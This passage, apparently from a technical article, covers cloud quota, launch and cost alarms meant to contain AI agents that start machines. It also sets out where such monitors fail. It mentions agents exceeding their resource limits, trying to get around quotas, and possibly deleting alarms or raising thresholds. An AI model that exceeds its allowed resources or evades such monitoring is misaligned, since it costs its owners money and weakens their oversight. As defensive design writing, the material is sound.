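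CloudTrail, AWS's log of API calls, offers another early signal because it records each launch, and customers can write rules that react to particular calls. Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, measured how long events took to reach storage in the accounts of Tracebit, a security company. The average was about two and a half minutes, and 99% of events arrived in just over five. Fewer than 1 in 3,000 took more than ten minutes, although the slowest took over 16 hours. In a region with very little activity, nearly every event took five minutes, so a launch in an unused region may show up slightly later than one in a busy region.

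Cost data takes much longer to arrive. A reply in AWS re:Post's *How long does AWS Cost Explorer take to update all data* quotes AWS as saying that the tool refreshes at least once every 24 hours, with some data arriving later. AWS updates its budget tool up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart (AWS, 2026). A charge that takes 24 hours to appear and just misses an update could take 36 hours to set off a budget alert.

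### The loss at $100 an hour

Suppose an agent starts machines that cost $100 an hour in total and leaves them running. If the signal takes d hours and somebody needs another h hours to shut the machines down, the loss is:

100 × (d + h)

The table compares a person who responds in half an hour with one who is asleep and takes eight hours. The alarm thresholds are low enough that these machines trigger them.

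| Signal | Delay | Spent before the signal | Spent with a half-hour response | Spent with an eight-hour response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS usage alarm | 5 minutes (assumed) | $8 | $58 | $808 |
| AWS launch event | 5 minutes | $8 | $58 | $808 |
| Google Cloud or Azure quota alert | 15 minutes (assumed) | $25 | $75 | $825 |
| AWS automatic notice | 1 hour | $100 | $150 | $900 |
| AWS automatic notice, slowest in Wittig's test | 3 hours | $300 | $350 | $1,100 |
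| Cost data | 24 hours | $2,400 | $2,450 | $3,200 |

During the day, a usage alarm limits the loss to $58, compared with $2,450 for an alarm based on cost data. At night, most of the loss comes from waiting for a person to respond, so replacing a one-hour notice with a five-minute alarm saves only $92 out of $900. A program that stopped the machines one minute after that alarm would limit the loss to $10 at any time of day.

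Early signals matter more when an agent keeps adding machines. The throttled EC2 loop described earlier launches two m8g.xlarge machines a second. If a launch alert arrives after five minutes and somebody stops everything half an hour later, the machines will have cost about $220. If the first signal takes an hour and the response still takes half an hour, they will have cost about $1,455, assuming quota and capacity allow that many machines.

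### Generous quotas hide runaways

Four machines with 4 vCPUs each use 80% of a 20-vCPU quota but 1.4% of a 1,152-vCPU quota. Under the larger quota, an 80% alarm doesn't go off until the agent has 231 of these machines. The agent could run 230 m8g.xlarge machines indefinitely, at $991 a day, without setting off the alarm. If the account had the same quota in each of 17 regions, the agent could spend almost $17,000 a day this way.

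A fast loop would reach the 231st machine in about two minutes. An agent that fails to shut down one machine an hour would take nearly ten days to get there and spend about $4,800. So a percentage alarm on a generous quota can catch a sudden runaway but works poorly against a slow one.

The DN42 agent's duplicated stacks would have been somewhere in between. If the account had a quota of 1,152 vCPUs and the agent put every copy in the same region, three copies would have used 63% of the quota, and the fourth would have set off the alarm.

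The simplest remedy is to set the alarm at a number of vCPUs instead of a percentage of the quota. If an agent needs 16 vCPUs, the alarm can go off at anything above 20, whatever the quota is. In regions the agent has no reason to use, even one running machine should set off an alarm. Using a fixed number also avoids Google's out-of-date quota readings.

### False alarms

Tight quotas have the opposite problem, because normal work can set off the alarm. The test agent described earlier normally uses 16 of its 20 vCPUs and briefly uses all 20 when it replaces a machine. An alarm set to go off above 80% would do so at every replacement, and the owner would soon ignore it. If replacements take only a few minutes, the alarm could instead go off only after utilisation has stayed at 100% for half an hour.

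A refused launch is often a better signal under a tight quota, because it shows that the agent tried to launch more than its owner planned. Google Cloud samples a quota-error metric every minute, and its guide suggests an alert for any error. On AWS, a rule can match launch requests in CloudTrail that failed with a quota error.

Even correct alerts can become tiresome. AWS repeats its automatic notices every six hours at 95% utilisation or above, and every 24 hours below that. A notice stays on the customer's health dashboard for seven days, even if usage has since fallen. Customers can also get alerts when their usage hasn't changed, if AWS has just started monitoring a quota that was already nearly full.

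Coop's alerts on API request rates went off constantly until Coop excluded read-only requests. Its other alerts kept starting and stopping because of gaps in Google's data. Coop fixed this by having each check use the most recent reading from the past six hours, but that could also keep an alert open after an agent has deleted its machines.

### What a quota alarm misses

Not every quota has an alarm. AWS's automatic notices cover only some quotas. Google Cloud says that App Engine, its web-hosting service, and Cloud SQL, its managed database, don't support quota metrics. Coop found more than 370 Google quota metrics that its general query couldn't cover, because each service labels its metrics differently. In May 2026, Coop exceeded one of these quotas, for network routes, without getting an alert. Some of its production services went down, and Coop took a long time to find the cause.

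An agent can also spend money without changing its quota utilisation, for example by leaving machines on, switching to a more expensive machine of the same size or buying a Savings Plan. Quota alarms may miss an agent that keeps replacing machines, because its vCPU count barely changes. An alert on the number of launches in CloudTrail would catch these replacements.

InfoQ recommends setting up alerts for three kinds of API call before an agent gets its first credentials: launching machines, calling models on Bedrock and creating CloudFormation stacks. An alert on stack creation would have revealed the DN42 agent's second stack within minutes. An alert on every model call would be useless in an account that uses Bedrock normally, so it makes more sense to count requests per minute. That count doesn't show how many tokens each request uses.

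Google Cloud now has faster cost controls for some of this spending. Nambi (2026) announced two in July in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*. One detects unusual daily spending from early estimates, before Google reports the actual costs. The other blocks further use of a service within minutes after spending reaches a monthly cap.

Google Cloud's spend cap acts on estimated costs calculated from list prices. Google's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four eligible services: the Gemini API, Google's agent platform (formerly Vertex AI), Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. Customers can't use the cap to limit spending on virtual machines, and it doesn't stop virtual machines that are already running.

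Model use can become expensive within minutes. According to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*, caps set in Google's AI Studio take about ten minutes to act, and the customer pays for anything spent in the meantime. At $6,000 an hour, the maximum in the earlier Bedrock example, that delay would cost $1,000. If somebody lifts an enforced cap in Google Cloud's billing console, it won't act again that month unless they also raise the amount, so an agent shouldn't have permission to change the cap.

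### When the alarm raises the quota

Many quota alarms exist to prevent outages, so the usual response to them is to get more quota. In its notice to Wittig, AWS recommended reviewing usage and requesting an increase if needed. This advice is sensible for a growing business, but it could lead a busy administrator to approve extra machines for a runaway agent.

Some customers automate this response. In an example from Google Cloud, a program detects that a project is using 19 of its 20 CPUs and requests a quota of 100. If Google grants it, utilisation falls from 95% to 19%, although every machine is still running. An alarm set at 80% would then clear, and it wouldn't go off again until the agent was using more than 80 CPUs.

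Barking Iguana's example connects its 70% alarm to a function that requests double the quota. Microsoft likewise suggests having an Azure alert call the quota API to raise the limit automatically. Neither setup suits an account whose quota is meant to contain an agent. In such an account, a quota increase request should set off an alarm, since it may be the first sign that the agent is trying to get around its limit.

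### What an alarm should trigger

AWS's *REL01-BP04 Monitor and manage quotas* (2022) describes setting up quota alarms without a process for responding to them as a common mistake. For an agent, the first response should be to automatically revoke its permission to create resources or change quotas, which is easy to reverse if the alarm was false. AWS's budget tool can apply a similar restriction, but only after cost data arrives.

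Blocking new launches doesn't stop machines that are already running. If the account contains only the agent's test machines, a program can stop them immediately. On AWS, stopping a machine ends its compute charges and normally keeps its disks, so the owner can inspect the work later. In a shared account, a person should choose which machines to stop, because a program could easily shut down a production service.

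The alarm should also send a message that somebody can act on without investigating first. "The test agent is using 60 vCPUs in Oregon, up from its usual 16, and costs about $2.70 an hour" is much more useful than "EC2 quota utilisation exceeds 80%". A list of the agent's machines would help too. At night, the message should go to a phone that somebody will answer.

An agent with full access to its account could delete the alarm or raise its threshold. AWS lets customers create alarms in a separate monitoring account that reads metrics from the agent's account. The agent doesn't need access to that monitoring account. The program that responds to the alarm should also use credentials that the agent can't change.

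The customer can test all of this with the five 4-vCPU machines from the earlier quota test. Running them for ten minutes instead of one costs about 15 cents and gives the alarm time to go off. The alarm threshold has to be below 20 vCPUs. Once it goes off, the agent should be unable to launch anything, even after the customer deletes a machine to make room.
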